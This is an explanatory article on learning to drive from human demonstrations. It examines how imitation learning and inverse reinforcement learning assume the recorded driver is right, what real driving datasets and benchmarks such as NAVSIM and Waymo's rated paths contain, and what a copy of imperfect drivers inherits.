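# The assumption that experts act optimally, and its consequences for learning from human driving data

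## How machines learn from demonstrations and where they assume the expert is right

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone performing it. Driving is one of its oldest applications. Sensors record a car's surroundings while a computer logs what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. Engineers use these recordings either to train a program that drives as the person did or to work out what the person was trying to achieve, so that a machine can pursue the same aims elsewhere. The approach is useful because people can often demonstrate a task that they could not program, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues point out in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the core techniques for autonomous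 robots.

Many of these methods assume that the person in the recording acted correctly, with at most occasional slips. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2024) includes this assumption in its opening summary, where the learner copies someone "who is assumed to be proficient". Drivers only partly fit that description, because they speed, roll through stop signs, lose attention and keep habits they would not defend. The consequences depend on where a method makes the assumption, and the two main families of methods make it in different places.

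### One driver at a junction

When a driver approaches an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, the situation (called the "state" in technical papers) is everything relevant at that moment, including the car's speed, its distance to the line, and whether anyone else is near. The action is what the driver does next with the wheel and pedals. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so a driver who stops at this sign nine times in ten has a policy that gives stopping a probability of 0.9. A demonstration is a recording of someone performing the task, stored as the situations they met and the actions they took.

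The person or program that provides the demonstrations is called the "expert", though the word does not imply skill. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which people corrected a driving program in a simulator, and it calls both the experienced and the inexperienced drivers "human experts". The program's driving scores were only 2 to 3 percent higher with the experienced group's corrections than with the inexperienced group's. Gavenski and colleagues prefer "teacher", because the information a teacher provides may or may not carry expert knowledge.

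A reward function represents a goal by assigning numerical scores to situations and actions. For the driver at the junction, it might add points for getting across, subtract a few for each second lost and subtract many for a collision. A policy is optimal if it achieves the highest expected total reward, and the regret of any other policy is how much less it achieves. Once someone has written the reward function, reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error.

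Driving can therefore be called optimal only with respect to a stated goal. A driver approaching a junction may want to be at work by nine, while a passenger may care more about not being thrown forward. A cyclist on the side road wants to know whether the car will yield, and the law requires a full stop. The same approach to the junction can be optimal under one of these goals and poor under the other three. Benchmark scores also depend on the chosen goal. PaIR-Drive, the training method in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), outscored recorded human drivers on a driving benchmark. Those drivers were suboptimal under the benchmark's scoring rule, but the result does not show how well they met their own goals.

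### Copying the action

Imitation learning trains a policy to act as the expert did in the demonstrations. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, the technique also used to train programs to label photographs. An engineer splits the recording into pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. A neural network predicts the action from the situation, a formula measures the error, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. After many rounds, the network can drive by predicting at each moment what the expert would have done.

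The scoring formula shows what the method counts as correct. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a driving simulator, the record holds the expert's throttle $\tau$, brake $b$ and steering $\delta$ twenty times a second, and training minimises the average of

$$\ell = H(\hat\tau-\tau) + H(\hat b-b) + (\hat\delta-\delta)^2 .$$

The hats mark the network's guesses, and $H$ is a penalty that grows with the size of the gap. Every term measures distance from the recorded action, and none penalizes crossing a stop line or speeding. So if the expert coasted where the law required a stop, a guess of "brake" increases the penalty. The paper also writes the expert's policy as $\pi^*$, which reinforcement learning research commonly reserves for the optimal policy.

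The driver's action became the correct answer during the development of ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* in 1988, learned from 1,200 simulated road images. For each image, a program supplied the correct answer, which was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. At that point Pomerleau only hoped to train the network on a human driver, though later accounts often say the first version learned this way. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he did so a few years later. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained, with the camera image as input and the person's current steering as the desired output. The paper still refers to the correct steering direction, but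 now "as dictated by the driver". The desired output was therefore whatever the driver did, whereas in 1988 it had followed from a stated goal.

Cloning does not require the assumption that the expert is right. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that with enough pairs of situations and actions, one can learn a person's decision rule without supposing that the actions were optimal. A clone used to predict what the car ahead will do should reproduce bad driving faithfully. Developers make the assumption when they let the same network drive, because they are then treating a record of what someone did as an instruction about what to do. A close match to the record does not establish that the network drives well. To find that out, developers need a closed-loop test, in which the network's own actions change what happens next.

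### Inferring the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses reinforcement learning by inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the first algorithms in 2000 and described the input as "observed, optimal behavior". Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used driving as its example of a task whose goal is hard to write down, since nobody can say exactly how to trade off speed, comfort and distance. It modelled the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of such features, with the weights unknown. Unlike copying the expert, learning a reward function lets a machine plan in a town where nobody recorded any driving. The approach has also been practical at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted travellers' route preferences to 110 million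 trips from Google Maps.

In a common version of the procedure, the engineer picks features of a drive, such as seconds lost and harshness of braking, and gives each a provisional weight. The program computes how a person with those weights would drive and adds up the resulting features. It compares these totals with those in the recordings and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. If recorded drivers lose two seconds at a junction and the predicted ones lose four, the program raises the penalty on lost time. It repeats these steps until the totals agree.

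Many reward functions fit the same recordings. A reward of zero everywhere makes any driving optimal, and Ng and Russell already needed extra rules of thumb to choose among the candidates. The assumption about the expert enters separately, when the program computes how a person with given weights "would behave". That step requires a rule for how a person's reward function produces their actions, which the data do not supply. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls this rule a model of behaviour and treats an IRL problem as incomplete until someone specifies one.

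### Three models of how goals produce actions

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. All three need a measure of how good an action is once its consequences count. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total reward a driver can expect by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally ever after:

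$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') .$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ comes next, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count compared with present ones.

The **optimal** model says that the driver only ever takes an action with the highest value:

$$P(a\mid s) > 0 \ \text{ only if } \ a \in \arg\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') .$$

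Real recordings quickly contradict this model. If drivers in the same situation sometimes stop and sometimes do not, the model can explain the data only if both actions have exactly equal value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) calls strict optimality potentially too restrictive for behavioural data and adopts a weaker assumption, that better actions are merely more likely to be chosen.

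The **noisily rational** model, also called Boltzmann-rational, is one such softer version:

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\,Q^*(s,a')\big)} .$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the driver picks the better action. Suppose halting is worth 10 and rolling through is worth 9. With $\beta=0$ the driver halts half the time, with $\beta=1$ about 73 percent of the time, and with $\beta=3$ about 95 percent. Ramachandran and Amir introduced this form to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2007, and counted it as an advantage that the expert need not be infallible. They kept the weaker assumption that the expert is trying to maximise the reward, and interpreted $\beta$ as the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to do so. Doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the recordings cannot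 determine $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards separately.

**Maximum causal entropy** arrives at a similar formula by another route. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, look at all the policies whose average features match the recordings and choose the most random one, on the principle that a model should commit itself to nothing the data do not require. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far and not on what comes later, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The resulting driver behaves as if maximising

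$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

that is, reward plus a bonus, with weight $\alpha$, for the entropy $H$ of the driver's own choices. The action probabilities are

$$P(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha\big)} ,$$

and $Q_{\text{soft}}$ follows the same recursion as $Q^*$, except that the maximum over next actions gives way to a smoothed one, $\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp(Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha)$. Put the plain maximum back and the optimal model returns.

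The two softer formulas make different assumptions about the driver's future choices. The noisily rational driver may make a mistake now, but values each action as if no mistakes will follow. The maximum-entropy driver's values account for randomness in later choices. Rawat and Rust point out that the randomness also has different meanings. Ramachandran and Amir's model treats it as error, while the entropy model treats it as part of what the driver maximises. Economists, who use the same mathematics to study how people choose, attribute it to preferences and circumstances that the person knows about and the observer does not. Under that interpretation, the driver who rolls through made no mistake. The formula alone cannot show which interpretation is correct.

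In all three models, the driver never takes a worse action more often than a better one in the same situation, as judged by the reward that the model attributes to the driver. This shared property matters more for driving than the differences between the models. The driver may slip, and where many actions are possible, slips may together outnumber the best action, but no single kind of slip may be more common than the best action. IRL assumes that the expert is right in exactly this sense, and recent work keeps the assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its main analysis that the expert follows the entropy model, and an appendix relaxes this only to allow an expert whose behaviour a nearby reward function would explain.

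A model is misspecified when it does not match how the person actually acts. Skalse and Abate argue that all three models are misspecified for people, because the relation between people's preferences and their actions is far more complicated. How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer who wants a car that imitates well can accept a reward function that differs from the driver's, provided that the car drives acceptably, but someone who wants to learn what the driver cares about needs the driver's actual reward function.

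### Four ways a demonstration can fall short

*Random error* varies from occasion to occasion and tends to average out. For example, a foot may slip, or a glance at the radio may delay braking by half a second. Pomerleau replaced some of the stored examples at random so that moments of incorrect steering by the human driver would not accumulate. The softer IRL models suit this kind of error. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for driving data they called "inherently noisy and imperfect". In the 2010 paper, Ziebart and two co-authors tested the causal version on simulated helicopter flights, which they made imperfect by adding noise to an optimal controller. Their method did at least as well as the demonstrations, while an earlier method, which looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor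 controller. Because the flaws in those flights were random by construction, the test supports only the claim that the method tolerates noise.

*Systematic error*, or bias, recurs in the same direction. A driver who underestimates how fast motorcycles approach will repeatedly pull out too early, and more recordings will only show the same pattern more clearly. This is an error by the driver's own standards, since the driver does not want a collision.

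Common but unsafe or illegal driving is not necessarily a mistake when judged by the driver's own goals. A driver who rolls through a stop sign may intend to, and may save a few seconds. The behavior falls short only when judged by another goal, such as obeying the law or protecting a pedestrian the driver failed to notice.

A person may also drive well and still set a poor example, because the driving suits human senses or abilities and not the machine's. A driver might creep over the line to see past a parked van, when a car with a sensor in its front bumper could have seen past it from behind the line. Or a driver might set off after a pedestrian's nod that the car's cameras did not pick up, so the recording shows the car moving off for no visible reason. Osa and colleagues address both the difference in bodies and the difference in what expert and learner can observe.

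### An invented stop sign

This example uses made-up numbers to keep the later arithmetic simple. A dataset contains 100 recorded approaches to one all-way stop, where the law requires every vehicle to halt at the line. No other road user is in sight in any of them. The car rolls through at 10 km/h in 80 approaches and stops fully in the other 20. We assume that the situation is identical in all 100 approaches and that rolling and stopping are the only two actions.

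The recorded policy is then 0.8 for rolling and 0.2 for stopping. A cloned policy has to match these probabilities, and an inferred reward function has to explain them. The recordings contain speeds and positions but not the drivers' reasons. Drivers would leave the same trace whether they were in a hurry, believed that 10 km/h counts as stopping, were thinking about something else, or had looked both ways and judged the halt pointless.

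## What recordings of human driving contain

In the invented example, 80 of 100 drivers broke the rule. Real rates vary widely with the road, the rule and the driver. Roadside counters, fixed cameras and drones record the general public, whereas many training datasets come from companies' own sensor cars. A violation rate from one source is therefore weak evidence of the rate in the other.

### The public on the road

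In Great Britain in 2024, 43 percent of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, 44 percent on motorways, and only 9 percent on undivided roads where the national speed limit applies, according to the official *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025) reports that in 2018 the shares were 51 percent on 30 mph roads and 50 percent on motorways.

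Officials take these measurements with automatic counters at about 80 sites, chosen so that nothing outside the car restricts the driver, according to the government's page on *speeds statistics* (2013). The sites avoid junctions, hills, sharp bends, speed cameras and traffic calming. The figures therefore describe the speeds people choose when unrestricted, and they probably overstate speeding across whole journeys. They also don't show whether the drivers meant to speed. If every driver aimed just below the limit and their speeds varied a little, close to half would be over it at any moment. Distinguishing such random error from a habit of driving at 80 mph where the limit is 70 requires the full spread of speeds or repeated recordings of the same driver.

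Red-light running varies widely between junctions. The drone recordings in *SinD 2.0* (2026) cover intersections with traffic lights in several Chinese cities. The highest rate among motor vehicles was 18.06 percent, at a site in Chongqing, and the second highest was 14.04 percent. A program compares each vehicle's path with the state of the lights and records a violation when the vehicle crosses the stop line or enters the middle of the junction on red or yellow. The count could therefore include cars that crossed the line on green and reached the middle after the light changed.

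For *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues filmed two intersections in Austin, Texas, in the spring and early summer of 2024, one for 18 days and the other for 36. Research assistants reviewed the footage frame by frame and coded 20,995 pedestrian crossings, 3,124 of which involved a vehicle. Drivers failed to yield in 368 (13.3 percent) of the 2,767 encounters that remained after the team removed incomplete records.

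The assistants counted a failure if the driver broke a legal duty to yield, or did not take reasonable care around a pedestrian already in the road. The second condition matters because it covers people who were crossing illegally. Drivers failed to yield to 34.8 percent of illegal crossers and to 12.4 percent of legal ones. (The paper's running text gives 10.9 and 3.1 percent here, but its table shows that those are the shares of illegal crossers among encounters where the driver failed to yield and where the driver yielded.)

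The rate also depended on the pedestrian's appearance. The last column below comes from a logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of one trait while holding others fixed, including whether the person was crossing legally.

| Pedestrian appeared | Drivers failed to yield | Comparison group | Adjusted relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhoused | 39.7% | 12.7% (no visible signs) | +113% |
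| Over 40 | 23.2% | 11.5% (aged 18 to 40) | +85% |
| Black | 16.9% | 12.5% (white) | +22% |
| Brown | 16.2% | 12.5% (white) | +22% |
| Male | 14.0% | 12.0% (female) | +22% |

The effects of age and of appearing unhoused are statistically clear, although the latter rests on only about 58 encounters, 23 of which were failures to yield. The estimates for gender and skin tone only just pass the conventional threshold for significance. Both cameras were in one city. The assistants also judged appearance and yielding from the same footage, so their expectations may have influenced borderline cases.

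Even so, the footage shows a systematic pattern. Chandra Bhat, who led the research, predicts in *Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) that a driverless car trained on the footage "would replicate what we're seeing now", though the study did not train a car. Haddad and colleagues suggest that unconscious bias may explain part of the pattern. If so, many of these drivers might disapprove of their behavior if they saw the figures, which would make it an error by their own standards, but video of an intersection cannot show whether they would.

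### Who drove the training cars

NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores planned paths against real recordings. Its scenes come from nuPlan, a dataset released by the driverless-car company Motional. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) calls nuPlan the largest annotated public driving dataset and uses a version with 120 hours of driving, recorded with eight cameras and five laser scanners. Papers on the benchmark call the driver a human expert. The drives were made in a company's instrumented cars, so they are not a sample of how the public drives.

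Recordings of human driving include behavior that few people would want a machine to copy. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* shows two examples from NAVSIM. A driver in Singapore goes the wrong way in the opposite lane, and a driver in Las Vegas turns left against the traffic light.

Dauner and colleagues also removed easy scenes, where a car that held its speed and heading would score above 0.8 out of 1, and scenes where the recorded human scored below 0.8. They removed the second group partly because such low scores often came from faulty annotations, such as misplaced bounding boxes. This left about 103,000 scenes for training and 12,000 for testing. The human's average score rose from 91 to 95 percent, and the score for holding speed and heading fell from 79 to 22 percent, so the human reference value that later papers quote partly reflects this filtering.

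*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 twenty-second segments that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, selected for rare events, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control nearby. In one trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, automatic search kept 0.1 percent of the distance, and human reviewers then kept 30 percent of that. Because of this selection, the share of a behaviour in the dataset does not show its share in ordinary driving. The logs also mix manual and autonomous driving, so the "expert" in some segments is a computer.

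A dataset may also show gentler driving than the traffic it represents. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compares how cars set off at intersections, slow to a stop and change lanes in an older Waymo collection and in separate recordings of commercial robotaxi operations in Phoenix, Arizona. The Waymo data under-represented short gaps between vehicles and sharp braking. The two sets differ in place, period and sensors, so the comparison cannot show why. The paper raises the possibility that processing smoothed the recorded movements. If so, anyone who used the dataset to measure tailgating would underestimate it.

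### How NAVSIM scores a drive

A planning program sees one moment of a recording and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The original score is

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12} .$$

The two factors in front of the fraction are penalties, and a 0 in either makes the whole score 0. $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Inside the fraction, $TTC$ checks that the car would not soon hit something if it held its course, and $C$ checks that acceleration is comfortable. $EP$ measures progress as the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed estimates it could safely cover.

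The same simulator can score the path the human actually drove. *Driving on Registers* (2026) lists the results for the test scenes as 100 for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. The formula then gives

$$\frac{5(0.875)+5(1)+2(0.999)}{12} \approx 0.948 .$$

The drivers lost nearly all of the five points on progress, because they covered less ground than the planner estimated they could. PDM-Closed itself gets 99.9 for progress, but only 94.6 for avoiding collisions and 89.1 overall.

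*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* labels test scenes in which the human scored below 85 as bad human driving. The drivers in these scenes averaged 100 on the collision and drivable-area scores but 60.1 on progress, so on this benchmark they were suboptimal mostly because they were slow. Some may have been dawdling, but others may have slowed for a good reason that the score does not count, such as a child near the kerb.

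A high score is equally weak evidence of lawful driving. The original formula has no term for the speed limit or for traffic lights, so a driver who turned left on red without endangering anyone might lose no points.

An extended version of the score, which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adopted from earlier work with small changes, fills some of these gaps. It adds penalties for running a red light and driving against traffic, and smaller deductions for drifting from the lane and for jerky or inconsistent plans. It still has no term for speeding. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* reports that the recorded human averages 90.3 on the test scenes under this version. In scenes where the human scored below 80, the average was 50.0, with 70.4 for traffic lights and 46.2 for lane keeping.

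### When the recorded driver fails a check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, ran the extended checks on the human path in all 103,288 NAVSIM training scenes. The driver scored zero on at least one check in 12,576 scenes, or 12.2 percent. Some scenes appear in more than one row below.

| Check | Scenes where the recorded driver scored zero | Share of all scenes |
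|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 2.1% |
| Driving direction | 876 | 0.8% |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% |

The human driver fails in one of every eight scenes, but not every failure is a mistake. A path fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of the route for two seconds outside an intersection. Drivers do that when they pass a parked van or give a cyclist room. Crossing a solid line may also be the right choice if the van blocks the lane and the road ahead is clear. Comparing the driver's path with the other available paths helps show whether the scene or the driver explains a failure. Guo and colleagues had labels for 16,384 candidate paths in every scene. In the typical scene where the human failed lane keeping, 88 percent of the candidates failed too. In the typical scene where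 the human passed and the candidates' results differed, about a third of the candidates failed. Many of the human failures therefore seem to reflect the road layout or an obstacle more than careless steering.

The traffic-light failures are more serious, but about half of them give no reason to think the driver chose badly. In 1,057 of the 2,156 scenes, all 16,384 candidates failed the check, perhaps because the car was already past the line when the four seconds began or because the map linked the wrong light to the lane. In the other 1,099 scenes, around 1 percent of the dataset, some other path would have passed. The Las Vegas turn shows that the recordings contain real violations, but someone would have to watch the remaining clips to count them.

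The very low number of collisions calls for a different caution, because Dauner and colleagues had already removed scenes in which the human driver scored poorly. The software environment can also alter the labels. When Guo and colleagues regenerated them on a newer Intel processor with default settings, none of 4,992 scenes fully matched the released file. They traced the difference to a numerical library that picks different routines for different processors. They counted human failures on the older processor type, which reproduced nearly all of the released labels exactly.

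Cao and colleagues anticipated that sensible driving would sometimes fail a check, so their scoring program cancels a penalty whenever the recorded human committed the same violation in the same scene. They give the example of briefly entering the opposite lane to get past an obstacle. They also acknowledge that this is risky because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety". The program cannot distinguish a driver who passes a parked van from one who runs a light, so it cancels the penalty in both cases.

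The same rule is also used in training. A planner called GTRS-Dense learns to predict how each of the 16,384 candidate paths would do on each check, then picks one. When the human failed a check, the program that writes the planner's training labels marks every candidate as passing it. This builds the assumption that the expert was right into labels that are supposed to measure quality independently of the expert. In 10.9 percent of scenes, it erased a distinction between better and worse candidates that training would otherwise have used.

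Guo and colleagues then continued training the planner with the original labels restored. On test scenes where the human had failed a check, lane keeping improved by 2.5 to 3.5 points compared with continued training on the released labels. Successive plans became less consistent with each other, and the overall score showed no clear difference, so it remains unclear which labels produce the better driver.

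### Waymo's rated paths

People could in principle recognise a good reason for breaking a rule, which automatic checks cannot do. Xu and colleagues collected human judgements for Waymo's rare-event segments. For the five seconds after a critical moment, a model generates up to 64 possible paths, and a selection step usually cuts these to fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three and score them. Each path starts with ten points and loses two for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults coincide. At least one of the three paths has to be acceptable.

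*Poutine* (2025), which presents a driving model trained on this dataset, reports that the path the car actually took scores 8.13 out of 10. Raters scored paths that a model had generated, and the 8.13 measures how close the recorded path came to those, not how well raters thought the drivers drove. A path near enough to a rated one receives that path's score. Beyond that distance the score falls steeply, though never below 4. The recorded path can therefore lose points because the nearest rated path had a fault, or because the car did something reasonable that was not among the three rated paths.

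The permitted distance is also large. For a car that starts at about 40 km/h or faster, it is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise after five seconds. Seven metres can separate a car waiting at a stop line from one standing in the junction, so a path could match a well-rated one under this measure and still break the rule that the raters were told to enforce.

The ratings do help show whether closeness to the recorded path is a good test of driving. Across 19 programs submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between closeness to that path and the rater-based score. WayNet was among the best at staying close to the recorded path, yet its rater-based score was well below that of most others. HMVLM strayed further from the recordings than many of its competitors but ranked near the top with the raters. Finding out how good the recorded driving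 itself was would require raters to score it blind, mixed in with the generated paths.

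## What a copy of an imperfect driver inherits

Suppose an engineer trains a cloned policy on unlimited recordings of imperfect drivers, using a network flexible enough to represent any policy. Any faults left in the cloned policy then come from the drivers or from the cloning method.

### What cloning learns from unlimited data

Many cloning programs predict a probability for each action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives the usual training objective for them, which is to minimise the average of $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$ over the recorded pairs of situation and action. The penalty is large when the network gave a low probability to something the driver did. With unlimited data, the average penalty in one situation is

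$$-\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ the network's. It is smallest when the two are equal.

In the invented stop-sign example, 80 of 100 drivers rolled through at 10 km/h and 20 stopped. If the network gives rolling a probability $p$, its average penalty is $-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$. The penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the network copies the drivers exactly ($p = 0.8$). It would be 1.33 for a network that stopped four times in five, and infinite for one that always stopped. Training therefore penalizes the network for obeying the law more often than the drivers did.

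The car's behaviour also depends on how the program turns probabilities into an action. If it samples, choosing each action with the probability the network predicts, the car rolls through 80 percent of the time, as the drivers did. If it always takes the most likely action, the car rolls through every time and breaks the law more often than the drivers did.

Other programs predict a single number and minimise the squared error, as the CARLA study did for steering. For speed at the stop line, the error is $0.8(v-10)^2 + 0.2v^2$, which is smallest at the average, 8 km/h, a speed at which nobody drove. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) explains that cloning by regression gives one action per situation and fits poorly when people do several distinct things. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a program that predicts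 the average steers into it.

Averaging across drivers works better on random errors, because small steering errors to the left and right of the lane's centre cancel. The average can therefore be steadier than any single driver.

If the figures were reversed, 60 recordings would show a full stop and 40 would show a car rolling through at the same 10 km/h because the driver's attention lapsed.

| Recordings | Copy that samples | Copy that takes the likeliest action | Copy that predicts average speed |
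|---|---|---|---|
| 80 roll, 20 stop | Rolls through 80% of the time | Always rolls through | Crosses at 8 km/h |
| 60 stop, 40 roll | Rolls through 40% of the time | Always stops | Crosses at 4 km/h |

The middle column changes from the worst driver at the junction to the best, although the program is the same in both rows.

### When the copy beats its teachers

The copy in the second row always stops, so it is better than every driver it learned from only if all of them sometimes fail to stop. That happens if each driver means to stop but forgets on 40 percent of approaches. If 60 drivers always stop and the other 40 never do, the copy is only as good as the 60 careful ones.

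Choosing the most likely action amounts to taking a majority vote among the recordings. With two possible actions, the vote removes errors that are independent of one another and in the minority. If five drivers each independently fail to stop at a stop sign 40 percent of the time, most of them still stop 68 percent of the time. With 100 drivers, the figure is about 97 percent. But if a hedge hides the sign and they all miss it together, adding drivers doesn't help. With many possible actions, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one. The three behavioural models of inverse reinforcement learning place the same restriction on a driver's errors.

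In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a model outperforms the best of the experts who produced its training data. They prove that a model that chooses actions with the probabilities it learned can't do this if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example. Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the best expert's. To do better, the model has to favour the likelier actions. It can do this through a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which in its common form changes each probability $p(a)$ to one proportional to $p(a)^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes, and near zero the model almost always picks the likeliest action. At $\tau=0.5$, a model trained on the second dataset stops 69 percent of the time instead of 60, while one trained on the first rolls 94 percent of the time instead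 of 80.

Zhang and his co-authors tested the idea on chess. They trained models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess server, using only games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included moves and results but not ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its difficulty levels. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on.

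Zhang and colleagues explain this by proposing that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The vote also didn't remove much of the players' weakness. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 percent. Some of the other 70 percent were surely good moves too, since a position may have several, but the model still tended to lose to Stockfish's lowest level.

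A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), used simulated experts who wrote sentences about an invented world. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. A language model trained on sentences from 100 experts, each right about only 20 percent of the facts, answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The experts' false answers were spread over many alternatives, so the true answer was usually the most common one, even though only about 20 percent of the experts knew it.

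Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions. They also study a second way to outperform the experts, in which people contribute more data on the subjects they know best. Something similar might happen on the road if residents who know an awkward junction make most of the trips through it, but this would not correct a habit that the residents share.

In footage that Haddad and colleagues collected in Austin, drivers failed to yield about three times as often to pedestrians who appeared unhoused as to others. The rule a copy uses to choose its actions could greatly change that disparity. Suppose the copy's only input were whether the pedestrian appeared unhoused. If it sampled actions at the rates drivers took them, it would reproduce the disparity, as Chandra Bhat predicted. If it always took the most likely action, it would yield to everyone, because most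 drivers yielded to both groups. But a real network would also receive the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. For any combination of these inputs where most drivers failed to yield, a copy that took the most likely action would never yield, and the disparity could end up larger than in the footage.

### Two sources of regret

A copy's regret has two parts. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy, $\pi^*$ for the optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ for the copy. Then

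$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_E)}_{\text{expert's shortfall}} + \underbrace{J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{copying gap}} .$$

Suppose a full stop earns 1 and rolling through earns 0. In the first dataset the drivers average 0.2, so their shortfall is 0.8. A network trained on 100 approaches would typically have an error of about 0.04 in its estimate of the drivers' stopping rate, and one trained on 10,000 would have an error of about 0.004. If the copy samples its actions, more data therefore shrinks its copying gap towards zero, but the drivers' shortfall stays at 0.8. The gap can also be negative, as in the second dataset, where the copy that always stops has a gap of −0.4, which cancels the drivers' shortfall of 0.4.

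If the reward instead counted only seconds saved, the drivers who rolled through would be optimal and the copy that always stops would have the largest regret.

Theorems about imitation usually concern only the gap between the copy and the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines regret relative to an expert who "is not assumed to be optimal". This regret can therefore be provably small even when the model faithfully copies a dangerous driver.

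The expert's quality affects how hard it is to close the gap between the copy and the expert. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire consider a copy that disagrees with the recorded action a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. For an arbitrary expert, their bound on the lost reward is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so halving the bound requires cutting the disagreement to a quarter. For a near-optimal expert, the bound is proportional to $\epsilon$, plus a small term for the expert's own shortfall. This is because an optimal expert alternates only between equally good actions, so a copy that settles on one of them loses nothing. When a poor driver alternates between stopping and rolling, the copy's reward depends on which one it settles on.

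### Why small errors compound

Cloning would have a further problem even if the expert were perfect. A copy that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches a position the expert never occupied. The recordings contain no example of recovering from there, so the copy's next prediction is likely to be worse. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

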